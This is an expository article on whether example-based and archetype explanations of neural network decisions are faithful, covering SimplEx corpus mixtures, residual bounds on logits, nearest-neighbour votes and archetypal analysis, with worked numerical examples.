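# Faithfulness of archetype and example-based explanations of neural network decisions

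## What would make an explanation by examples faithful?

Explanations by examples aim to make a machine-learning model's decisions understandable to people by pointing to other cases, whereas many other methods score the parts of an input. For example, a doctor might use a neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights to fit data. If the network predicts that a patient with pneumonia has a high risk of dying, the doctor also receives the records of some similar earlier patients. Some methods list only the most similar cases. Others present the decision as a weighted mixture of cases, say 60 per cent of one patient and 40 per cent of another.

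Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, liken explaining decisions by examples to the way people draw on earlier experience, and expect it to suit users who know little about machine learning. But a network may not have reached its decision by recalling earlier cases, and an ordinary one keeps no copy of them after training. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the network reached its decision, and judging this requires some idea of what happens between input and decision.

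### From an image to a decision

A network that sorts images of single handwritten digits into ten classes might receive each image of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers, one grey value per pixel. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes the results on. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's *latent representation* at that layer. If the last layer before the output produces 50 numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional space, the *latent space*. Training tends to gather images of the same digit in the same region of that space, even when their pixels differ a lot.

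The network's last layer, the *linear head*, computes one score per digit, called a *logit*, which is a weighted sum of these 50 latent numbers plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose an untidy 9 receives a logit of 3 for "9", 2 for "4", 0 for "7" and very low logits for the other digits. The powers of *e* are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1 for the first three, which gives probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent, so the network classifies the image as a 9.

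Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, write the same chain in symbols. If *x* is the image, *g* all the layers up to the latent representation *h*, and *A* the weights of the head (with the constant left out), then

*h* = *g*(*x*),  *y* = *Ah*,  *p* = softmax(*y*).

Nearly all the complexity is in *g*. Because the head is linear, the average of two latent representations produces exactly the average of their logits. Averaging pixels doesn't guarantee this, and a blend of a 4 and a 9 may produce logits with no simple relation to those of either image. This is why Crabbé and colleagues mix cases in latent space. The rule doesn't extend to the output probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

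### A place among other cases

A *convex combination* of points is a weighted sum of them whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The set of all convex combinations of the points is their *convex hull*. If the latent representation of each reference image were a nail in a board, the convex hull would be a rubber band stretched around the outermost nails, together with everything inside it. For example, nails at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) give a triangle. The point (1, 2) lies inside it and is a quarter of (0, 0), a quarter of (4, 0) and half of (0, 4). As a point moves towards a nail, that nail's weight approaches one.

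The point (3, 3) lies outside the band, so no convex combination reaches it. The nearest point of the hull is (2, 2), about 1.4 away, and this distance is the *residual*. A large residual means that no weighting of the reference images can reproduce the representation. The same definitions apply in latent spaces, which have many more dimensions than a board.

The *corpus* is the set of reference examples. In the method of Crabbé and colleagues, the user chooses it freely, so a doctor can include patients she has treated herself. An *archetype* is an extreme point at the outer edge of the data. An algorithm fits the archetypes so that the other points are approximately convex combinations of them. A *prototype* is a reference vector or case with which a model, or an explanation of it, compares an input. It is often a typical member of its class, such as an ordinary handwritten 3.

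### The origin in case-based reasoning

Explaining by precedent is older than its use on neural networks. In case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. Its advocates thought it inherently transparent. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quote a 1996 remark by Leake, a researcher in the field, that actual prior cases give a user "compelling support for the system's conclusions". Such a program can explain its solution without extra computation, because the cases it shows the user are the ones it used.

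Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, extended the format to models that do not reason from cases. They proposed using the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. Keane and Kenny (2019) describe the method in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. The network predicted deaths from pneumonia. For a new patient, the system took the activations of the network's hidden layer (the patient's latent representation), computed the straight-line distance to the representation of every training patient, and returned the nearest ones. At about the same time, a Korean group around Shin and Park built a similar system that compared the inputs themselves, giving more weight to the features on which the network's predictions depended most. One of their measures identified those features by setting a feature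 to zero and recording how much the prediction changed.

Keane and Kenny call such pairings twin systems, in which the network predicts and a separate case-based module running on the same data supplies the explanation. They also cite a distinction from older literature between *transparency*, an account of how a system reached its answer, and *justification*, an account of why the answer is a good one. In a case-based program, the retrieved cases provide both. When the cases come from a second module, they may justify an answer that the network reached in another way.

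### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the usual distinction between *faithfulness*, how well an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its decision, and *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose scanning left a grey smudge in the corner of most of the nines in the training set, and the digit network has learned to rely on the smudge, so it classifies a smudged 4 as a 9. One explanation shows three nines with open loops, which a separate program picked because their pixels resemble those of the input. A viewer will readily accept that the 4 looks like a 9. But the program never used the network and would have returned the same images for any other network, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Another explanation shows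 a smudged 2, a smudged 7 and a smudged 9, which the network places close to the input because of the smudge. This looks like a malfunction to the viewer, but it reflects what drove the decision.

Hanawa and colleagues found something close to this contrast when they compared ways of picking the most relevant training image. Pixel distance ignores the network, so its ranking of training images stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example on a prediction, do depend on the network, but the image they ranked highest belonged to the predicted class in only 37 per cent of cases on average, against 62 per cent for pixel distance. A user who asks why an image was classified as a cat and is shown a dog is unlikely to be persuaded. Hanawa and colleagues treat dependence on the network as a minimal requirement, so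 meeting it does not establish that influence functions are faithful.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility separately from faithfulness, where utility is whether an explanation helps someone do a task better. A faithful explanation also does not make the model right. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness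 from reliability, the match between a model's predictions and the world. For example, a faithful explanation of the network that relies on smudges would reveal that it reads digits poorly.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging explanations simply faithful or unfaithful. However, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general definition of faithfulness leaves open how to interpret an explanation as a claim about the model, and that one has to settle this before measuring faithfulness. Their analysis covers explanations that score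 input features or select passages of the input. The definition leaves, if anything, more open for explanations by example, because "this case is like those cases" can mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "like those cases"

An explanation by examples can make a *geometric claim* about where the input's latent representation lies among those of other cases. Anyone with access to the network can check this claim by measuring. It is false if the residual is large, or if cases that the explanation omits lie nearer than the ones it shows. The claim must also specify the layer and the distance measure. Hanawa and colleagues found that the training image closest to the input by straight-line distance in the last hidden layer belonged to the predicted class in 88 per cent of cases on average. When they ranked the same representations by dot product (multiplying the two vectors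 entry by entry and adding the results), this fell to 58 per cent.

A geometric claim can be true but explain little, since even a network with random weights places every image somewhere among the others. At the last hidden layer of a trained network, the position does matter, because the linear head computes the logits from it. If the residual is zero, the input's logits are exactly the weighted mixture of the corpus logits. Even there, the person giving the explanation, rather than the network, computes the mixture.

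The *computational claim* is that the model reaches its output by comparing the input with stored cases. The claim is false if deleting the cases and rerunning the model gives the same output. It is false for an ordinary digit classifier, because the head multiplies the latent representation by fixed weights and uses no training images. Each logit does measure how well the representation agrees with a fixed row of weights, which is a kind of comparison, but that row is not one of the nines displayed as examples.

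An explanation may also make a *causal claim*, that certain training examples produced the decision. This is a claim about *influence*, the change in a prediction that would follow from removing or reweighting a training example. It is false if the network makes the same prediction when retrained without those examples. The explanation must specify which examples to remove and whether to remove them together, because removing one of a thousand near-identical images of a nine makes no difference, while removing all of them may change the prediction. Influence scores also differ from mixture weights in that, as Crabbé and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to reconstruct a prediction from influence scores.

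One of these claims can be true when another is false. The patients whom a doctor enters into a corpus may lie close to a new patient in latent space but have had no influence on the network, because it never trained on them. Conversely, a mislabelled 4 could shift the boundary between two classes and so change the decision on an image far from it. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and an explanation that is faithful to the geometry can mislead a reader who takes it as an account of the computation.

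Some researchers would judge faithfulness by behaviour alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with the explanations that language models give of their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A set of neighbours could meet that standard even if the network never compared the input with them. This definition is defensible, but it doesn't test whether the network makes such a comparison.

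### Added after training, or built in

Which of these claims an explanation could support depends on how it was produced. A *post-hoc* explanation is made for a trained network without changing it. The system of Caruana and colleagues and the corpus method of Crabbé and colleagues are both post-hoc. *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2026) also fits archetypes to the latent spaces of trained networks, so the user does not have to choose a corpus. Post-hoc methods do not add a comparison with cases to the network, so if the network made none already, mixture weights from such methods support at most a geometric claim.

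Other designers build the reference points into the network. The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) calculates its output from the distances between an image's latent representation and those of prototypes, so it classifies an image as a 3 because its representation is close to that of a prototypical 3. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) replace a layer's representation with the nearest convex combination of archetypes and pass only that combination on. The next layer therefore receives the same weights that a user reads, and any part of the representation outside the archetypes' convex hull is removed from the computation. After a post-hoc decomposition, the network would still use that part. Wedenborg and colleagues acknowledge that how the weights affect the output is a separate question if the later layers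 are non-linear.

Building a comparison with examples into a network makes it possible to claim that the network computes its decision from that comparison, but it does not establish what the comparison means. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text inside a language model. Many researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later studies cast doubt on that use.

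*Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes perhaps the clearest case, the *wrapper box*. The method removes a trained language model's head and feeds the model's latent representations to a simple classifier. In one version, the five nearest training examples vote on the class. On two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the wrapped models mostly performed about as well as the originals. The computational claim holds by construction, but only for the wrapper. The original model with its linear head was a different classifier, and the layers that produce the representations remain as opaque as before.

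Even so, faithfulness depends on how much of the vote is shown. Five examples are easy to display, but a decision tree in the same role may use far more than anyone will read, and Su and colleagues accept that showing a selection gives up some faithfulness for simplicity. A selection can also contradict the decision. If the vote is three to two and the two nearest neighbours are on the losing side, showing only those two suggests a class the model did not predict. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples that agree with the prediction, which reads better but leaves out the votes against it.

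## How can a prediction be written as a weighted mix of examples?

A wrapper box replaces a network's head with a vote among training examples, so it explains a slightly different classifier. With SimplEx, Crabbé and colleagues leave the network unchanged and describe its output as a mixture of corpus examples. In an example they showed to clinicians, a network predicts that a patient named Joe will die of his prostate cancer. SimplEx returns two earlier patients, giving a weight of 66 per cent to Bill, who died of the disease, and 34 per cent to Max, who survived.

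These weights describe a position in latent space, not probabilities of death or survival. Of all the mixtures of the two patients, the one closest to Joe lies about two thirds of the way from Max to Bill.

### Finding the weights

SimplEx applies to networks that split into a latent map *g* and a linear head, as many classifiers do. It first passes the input and all *n* corpus examples through *g*, which gives the latent representations *h* for the input and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ for the corpus. The corpus examples need no labels. The method then looks for the weights that

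minimise ‖*h* − (*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ)‖,  with every *w* ≥ 0 and *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ = 1.

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the quantity to minimise is the distance between the input's representation *h* and a convex combination of the corpus representations. If *ĥ* is the closest such combination, the residual is *r* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖.

This optimisation problem is convex, so it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. There is exactly one closest point *ĥ*, although several sets of weights can sometimes produce it. To find it, Crabbé and colleagues give each corpus example an unconstrained number and use a softmax to turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The numbers start at zero, so all examples start with equal weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to reduce the squared distance. If a user wants to see only five examples, a penalty pushes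 all but the five largest weights towards zero.

The weights cannot be negative. Negative weights would make the fit much better, but the residual would no longer show whether the corpus suits the input. For example, the point (3, 3) lies outside the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), but it equals 0.75 of (4, 0) plus 0.75 of (0, 4) minus 0.5 of (0, 0). With negative weights, these three corners can reproduce every point in the plane. In the same way, 51 corpus examples would normally reproduce every point of a 50-dimensional latent space, so the residual would always be zero. It would also be hard to interpret a weight of minus 50 per cent on another patient.

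### Carrying the weights over to the logits

Because the head is linear, the same weights carry over to the logits:

*Aĥ* = *w*₁*Ah*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*Ah*ₙ.

The equation still holds if the head also adds a constant to each logit. Since the weights add up to one, averaging over the examples leaves each constant unchanged.

In a simple example, a network has two classes and a two-dimensional latent space, and its logits equal the two latent coordinates. The corpus consists of the three corners of the triangle, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). A new case at (2, 1) is half of the first corner plus a quarter of each of the other two, so the residual is zero.

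| Corpus example | Weight | Logits | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 0.98 |
| (0, 4) | 0.25 | 0 and 4 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.62 |
| The network's own output at (2, 1) | | 2 and 1 | 0.73 |

The weighted average of the examples' logits matches the network's logits exactly, but the same average of their probabilities misses the network's probability by 11 percentage points. The example at (4, 0) favours the first class by four logits, but its probability can't exceed one, so averaging probabilities understates its influence. For this reason, Crabbé and colleagues explain the logits instead. Anyone can still recover the network's probability by averaging the logits and then applying the softmax. But a doctor who sees each earlier patient's predicted risk next to a weight will probably average the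 risks, which doesn't give the model's prediction.

### How large a residual can be before the decision changes

Most inputs do not lie exactly inside the convex hull of the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues show that the residual then limits the error in the logits:

‖*Aĥ* − *Ah*‖ ≤ ‖*A*‖ × *r*.

Here ‖*A*‖ is the operator norm of the head, the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. The result follows from the head's linearity, which makes the error in the logits equal to the head applied to *h* − *ĥ*, a vector of length *r*.

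A user often cares less about the size of this error than about whether the mixture leads to the same class. Suppose that the network assigns the input to class *k*, and let *m* be another class. Let *a*ₖ and *a*ₘ be the two classes' rows of weights in the head. The margin *M* is the logit of *k* minus the logit of *m*. Replacing *h* with *ĥ* changes the margin by the dot product of *a*ₖ − *a*ₘ and *ĥ* − *h*. A dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the margin falls by at most ‖*a*ₖ − *a*ₘ‖ × *r*. It therefore stays positive if

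*r* < *M* / ‖*a*ₖ − *a*ₘ‖.

If this holds for every other class *m*, the mixture and the network must choose the same class.

The right-hand side is the distance from *h* to the boundary where the two classes have equal logits. If the mixture is closer to *h* than the boundary is, it is on the same side as *h*. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) use this distance to measure robustness in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*. For multinomial logistic regression, which classifies its input the same way a linear head with a softmax classifies *h*, they define the robustness of a decision as the smallest shift of the input that brings it to the boundary.

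In the example, the rows of weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference (1, −1) has length 1.41. The margin at (2, 1) is 1, so the mixture is sure to get the same class as long as the residual stays below 0.71. If the user leaves (4, 0) out of the corpus, the two remaining examples span only the line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4), and the closest point on it is (0, 1). The residual is then 2, well above the limit. The mixture's logits are 0 and 1, which favor the second class, while the network still chooses the first.

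Exceeding the limit does not always have this effect. With all three examples back in the corpus, a case at (6, 3) has (3.5, 0.5) as its closest mixture. The residual is about 3.5 and the limit about 2.1, but the mixture still favours the first class by three logits, as the network does, because the whole error runs parallel to the boundary. The condition can therefore prove that the mixture and the network agree, but not that they disagree. Checking it for each case takes little computation, since it requires only the residual, the logits and the weights of the head.

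### From examples to their features

A doctor who learns that Bill has a 66 per cent weight in the mix for Joe may want to know which of Bill's features matter, such as his age, tumour stage or treatment. To show this, SimplEx uses *integrated Jacobians*, which assign each input feature a share of a corpus example's position in latent space.

The calculation starts from a baseline input that carries as little information as possible. For handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues use a completely black image. No patient is free of information in this sense, so for medical data they use an imaginary patient whose features all equal the training average. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*⁰ to the corpus example *x* and records at each step how the latent representation responds to a small change in each feature. For feature *i*, the integrated Jacobian is

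*j*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂*g*/∂*x*ᵢ) d*t*,

where *t* is the fraction of the way covered and the derivative is the one at that point on the line. In practice, Crabbé and colleagues replace the integral with an average over 200 steps. The result is a vector in latent space, and the vectors of all features add up to the full shift from the baseline's representation to that of the corpus example.

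To get a single number per feature, SimplEx measures how far each vector points in the direction from the baseline to the new case. It takes the dot product of *j*ᵢ with *h* − *h*⁰, where *h*⁰ is the baseline's representation, and divides by the squared length of *h* − *h*⁰. If the residual is zero, multiplying each number by its corpus example's weight and adding the results gives one. A negative number means the feature moves the corpus example away from the new case.

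To illustrate this with the three-point example, suppose each input is an image of three pixels. Let the first latent number be the product of the first two pixels and the second be the third pixel. The image (2, 2, 0) then lies at (4, 0), the image (0, 0, 4) at (0, 4), and the black baseline image at (0, 0). On the path from black to (2, 2, 0), the first two pixels contribute equally, so each receives the vector (2, 0). The dot product of this vector with the new case, (2, 1), is 4, and dividing by the squared length of (2, 1), which is 5, gives 0.8. Multiplying by the example's weight of 0.5 gives each of the two pixels a share of 0.4. The third pixel of the image (0, 0, 4) has the remaining 0.2.

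The black image has a quarter of the weight in the mixture, but none of its pixels gets a share because the image is identical to the baseline. Another baseline would divide the shares differently. The shares belong to the pixels of the corpus images. When the network reads an untidy 9 as a 9, the shares show which strokes in the reference digits move those digits towards the untidy 9 in latent space, but not which strokes of the untidy 9 itself the network responded to.

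Integrated Jacobians extend Integrated Gradients, an established method that scores features by their effect on the output. Applying the head to an integrated Jacobian gives the Integrated Gradients score. The integrated Jacobian can't in general be recovered from that score, because the head loses information when it reduces a vector of perhaps 50 numbers to one number per class.

Crabbé and colleagues tested the feature scores on a corpus of 500 digit images and 100 test images. For each test image, they blackened the highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image, fitted a new mixture and measured how much the residual grew. If the scores pick out the pixels that matter for the reconstruction, the residual should grow a lot. They repeated the procedure with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients. When they blackened only a few pixels, the residual grew clearly more with the integrated Jacobians'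 choices, but with more pixels the two methods became equivalent.

This is decent evidence that the scores identify the pixels the mixture depends on. However, the comparison somewhat favours integrated Jacobians, because the test measures fit in latent space, while Integrated Gradients scores pixels by their effect on the output. The test also never alters the test image, so the network's decision on it stays the same. It measures whether the scores are faithful to the reconstruction, but other evidence is needed to show whether the reconstruction is faithful to the decision.

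### How closely the mixtures fit

All of this depends on whether the residuals are small in practice. Crabbé and colleagues measured the fit on two tasks. In the first, a network predicted from American cancer registry records whether patients would die of prostate cancer. About 94 per cent of the patients in the registry had not died of it, so they drew a balanced subset of 42,000, on which the network was 85 to 86 per cent accurate. The corpus consisted of 100 random training patients. The second task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 images, and the corpus consisted of 1,000 random training images. In both networks, the last latent representation had 50 numbers.

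They scored the fit with *R*², which compares the squared error of the mixtures with the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect fit scores one, guessing the average scores zero, and anything worse is negative. They calculated *R*² separately for latent representations and logits, and let each method use only *K* corpus examples. They repeated the experiment ten times with newly trained networks and new corpora.

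SimplEx scored close to one on both tasks, in latent space and for the logits. Its fit improved as *K* grew and levelled off at about five examples, even though the digit corpus contained 1,000 examples. The logits usually fitted better than the latent representations, probably because the heads remove some of the latent error. The head of the cancer network, for example, turns 50 numbers into two, so errors in at least 48 of the 50 independent directions have no effect on the logits.

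Two nearest-neighbour baselines averaged the *K* corpus representations closest to the input, one with equal weights and the other with weights inversely proportional to distance. Both peaked at a small *K* and got steadily worse as *K* grew, because they had to include more irrelevant examples. SimplEx can give such examples a weight close to zero. Its results also varied less from run to run, especially with the small cancer corpus. Another baseline, which builds the logits from contributions of training examples, did worse than guessing the average on both tasks.

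The three-point example shows that distance alone gives poor weights, because how much weight an example should get also depends on where the other examples lie. The case (2, 1) is equally far from (4, 0) and (0, 0), so both neighbour methods give these two examples the same weight. A plain average of all three examples gives (1.33, 1.33), a tie between the classes. Weighting by distance gives about (1.53, 0.95), which favours the right class but is still not (2, 1). The fitted weights reach (2, 1) exactly by giving (4, 0) twice the weight of (0, 0).

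SimplEx's advantage over the neighbour baselines in latent space is unsurprising, though. An average of neighbours is itself a convex combination, and SimplEx searches for the best one using the same distance measure as the score, so it can do worse only if the search fails. The more informative findings are that the remaining error was small, that about five examples were enough, and that the advantage also held for the logits.

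The fit may also be weaker in other settings. The corpora were random samples of the training data, and the test cases came from the same source. A doctor's own patients may come from a different one, and British patients tended to have larger residuals when the corpus was American. The digit network was also unusual because Crabbé and colleagues trained it with a strong penalty on large weights, to meet a requirement of the baseline based on training examples. The penalty lowered its accuracy from over 99 per cent to between 94 and 96, and may also have made its latent representations simpler and easier to fit. They found the same advantage over the neighbour baselines for a network that forecasts artificial time series, so the result is not confined to classifiers. But an average *R*² close to one doesn't guarantee that the mixture and the network agree on any particular patient. Checking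 that requires comparing the patient's own residual with the distance to the boundary.

### A vote among neighbours

The neighbour baselines go back to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), which compares an input with its closest training examples at every layer of a network. The method treats a prediction as less credible if the neighbours lend it little support, and it also uses the neighbours to explain the prediction.

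*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) presents EBE-DNN, a method that uses a single layer and is intended mainly for explanation. It trains a network, freezes it and records the latent representations of all training images at the chosen layer. For a new image, it finds the *k* training images whose representations point in the most similar direction (cosine similarity) and predicts their most common label. Each of the *k* images has a weight of 1/*k*. If seven out of ten images are cats, the prediction is "cat" and the explanation consists of all ten images.

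EBE-DNN and SimplEx both return weighted examples. SimplEx mixes the examples' latent representations, and its success depends on how closely the mixture matches the network's own representation and logits. EBE-DNN instead takes a weighted vote over the labels that people gave to ten training images. It doesn't reconstruct anything, so there is no residual. The vote is the prediction, much as in a wrapper box, and the ten images explain it completely. Whether they also explain the original network depends on how often the network's predictions match the vote.

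Dong and colleagues instead compared the vote's accuracy with the network's, using each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a common image network. They tested it on MNIST, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at every layer but one. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but its accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours did.

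They conclude that the explanations don't reduce accuracy, and with a well-chosen layer that seems right. But two equally accurate classifiers can make different decisions. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of images, because they may make their mistakes on different ones. And where the vote is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on some images. The improvement helps if the goal is a better classifier, but someone who wants to know why ResNet18 made its decision will sometimes get an explanation of a decision it didn't make.

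Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how often a neighbour's label agrees with the network's prediction, though with other networks and only one neighbour per image. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset. At the last layer, the nearest training image had the predicted label for 99.8 per cent of MNIST images and 88.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. At the first layer, the figures were 96.2 and 32.8 per cent. The MNIST result is weak evidence that neighbours reflect the network's behaviour, because digits are so easy that almost any two good classifiers will agree on them. CIFAR-10 is a harder test, and even at the last layer the labels disagreed with the predictions for about one image in eight.

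The choice of layer also affects which images count as similar. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, Dong and colleagues found that the early layers mostly returned images with similar colours and textures, while the middle layers returned cars with a similar front, headlights and visible tyres. Some images from the deepest layers looked quite unlike the photograph but still showed wheeled land vehicles. They infer from such sets of images which properties the network relies on, such as the shape of a cat's ears. This is plausible, but they did not alter the ears to see whether the prediction changed, and images of cats will share triangular ears whether or not the network uses them.

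### A corpus that the network never consults

SimplEx follows the network's computation more closely than a vote does, because it reconstructs *h*, the vector from which the head computes the decision. Replacing *h* with the mixture *ĥ* just before the head would change the logits by no more than the bound allows. If the residual is smaller than the distance from *h* to the nearest decision boundary, the replacement would not change the decision.

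But unlike the polytopal network of Wedenborg and colleagues, an ordinary network never makes that replacement when it runs. So deleting Bill from the corpus would change Joe's explanation but not his prediction.

SimplEx computes the weights from the latent representations alone, so they do not depend on the network's decision. If the two rows of the head in the three-point example are swapped, the case at (2, 1) has logits of 1 and 2, and the network now assigns it to the second class. The logits of the corpus examples also change, but their weights are still 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the residual is still zero. Two networks with the same latent map can therefore reach opposite decisions about a patient and receive the same mixture of earlier patients as the explanation, with an equally good fit.

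## What changes when the mix is made of extreme cases?

SimplEx lets the user choose the corpus, so two doctors who choose different earlier patients can get different explanations for Joe. Its mixtures also describe one patient at a time and reveal little about how the network arranges patients in general. Archetypal analysis instead computes the reference points from the data and describes every case as a mixture of the same few extreme cases.

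Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994, long before anyone used it on neural networks. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating one day often took a full day of computing, so researchers could simulate only a few days per project and wanted those days to represent the rest.

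### Fitting the archetypes

The method takes *n* data points, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a number *k* of archetypes, which the user chooses. Each archetype *z*ⱼ is a mixture of data points, and each data point is approximately a mixture of archetypes:

*z*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ⱼₙ*x*ₙ,  *x*ᵢ ≈ *s*ᵢ₁*z*₁ + … + *s*ᵢₖ*z*ₖ.

If the matrix *X* holds the data points as rows, and *C* and *S* hold the two sets of weights, the task is to

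minimise ‖*X* − *SCX*‖²,  with all weights ≥ 0 and every row of *C* and of *S* adding up to 1.

The method minimises the sum of the squared residuals of all data points. The constraints on *C* keep the archetypes inside the convex hull of the data, so no archetype can be more extreme than the data. The constraints on *S* make each description a convex combination, as in SimplEx. Minimising the residuals under these constraints approximates the hull of the data, which may have thousands of corners, by a shape with only *k* corners.

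The usual algorithm alternates between the two sets of weights. For example, the data might be the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with two archetypes that start at 1 and 3. The algorithm first keeps the archetypes fixed and finds the closest mixture for each data point, which is the problem SimplEx solves for a single input. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit exactly, while 0 and 4 have residuals of 1, so the total squared error is 2. The algorithm then keeps the weights in *S* fixed and moves the archetypes to where those weights fit best. They move outwards to 0.5 and 3.5, because 0 and 4 lie beyond their old positions. If an archetype moves outside the hull of the data, the algorithm returns it to the nearest point of the hull. Recomputing the weights in *S* lowers the error to 0.5. The next round moves the archetypes to about 0.15 and 3.85, and further rounds bring them ever closer to 0 and 4.

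Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, because it multiplies the unknown weights in *S* by the unknown weights in *C*. For example, with two data points at −1 and 1, one perfect solution puts the first archetype at −1 and the second at 1, and another swaps them. Averaging the weights of these solutions puts both archetypes at 0, where the squared error is 2. A convex function couldn't rise above 0 halfway between two points where it is 0. Swapping two archetypes is harmless, but in a non-convex problem the algorithm can also stop at a worse set of archetypes, depending on where it starts.

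A single archetype fits best at the average of the data. With more than one, at least one best solution places every archetype on the boundary of the data's convex hull. If there are as many archetypes as the hull has corners, the error is zero. Alcacer and colleagues fitted three archetypes to the MNIST images of the digit 9, using the 784 pixel values directly. They describe the results as a narrow upright 9, a narrow sloping 9 and a wide upright 9. Every other 9 is then represented by a point in the triangle between them. The algorithm returns only the images and the weights, so the descriptions are a human interpretation.

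### Corners, averages and directions

Other methods also summarise data with a few reference points or directions. *K*-means clustering represents each group of cases by its average. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. Nine points in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) serve to compare them: the corners themselves, plus (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0), (3, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 3). Once fitted to these points, each method describes a new case at (2, 1).

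| Method | What it finds | Description of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal analysis | Archetypes at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the three |
| *K*-means | Averages at (3.33, 0.33), (0.33, 3.33) and (0.33, 0.33) | Belongs to the first group |
| Principal components | Directions (1, −1) and (1, 1), starting from the mean (1.33, 1.33) | 0.71 along the first, 0.24 along the second |

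*K*-means puts the new case in the same group as (4, 0), although it is about 1.5 away from the group's average and between all three groups. The principal components locate it exactly, and the first alone accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. But they describe the case by directions rather than by other cases, and "0.71 along (1, −1)" is hard to explain to a doctor. Archetypal analysis also locates the case exactly, but describes it as a mix of extreme cases. Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommend it on similar grounds, saying that it is as interpretable as clustering but doesn't have to assign each case to one group.

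The drawback is that explanations depend more on unusual cases, so one unusual patient at the edge of the data can change the explanations of many ordinary patients. If the point at (4, 0) moves to (6, 0), the average of its group moves by only 0.67, but the archetype moves the full distance. The weight of the new case on that archetype then drops from 50 to 33 per cent, even though the case is still at (2, 1).

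Wedenborg and colleagues motivate the archetypes in their polytopal network partly with psychological evidence that people who learn categories by contrasting them can come to represent each category by an idealised extreme. That would make archetypes seem natural and plausible to people as explanations, but it has no bearing on whether a network's decisions depend on them.

### Archetypes of a trained network

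In their other 2026 paper, Wedenborg and colleagues apply the method to the latent spaces of trained image classifiers instead of to pixels. They study convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and exchange information between them. They analyse each layer separately, so the archetypes describe the whole layer and the weights show where a single image lies within it.

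At an early layer, the untidy 9 might be mostly a mixture of an archetype with thick strokes and another with slanted ones. At the last layer, it might be 70 per cent an extreme 9 and 30 per cent an extreme 4. A user could then see where in the network the resemblance to a 4 appears, which a list of similar images at one layer would not show.

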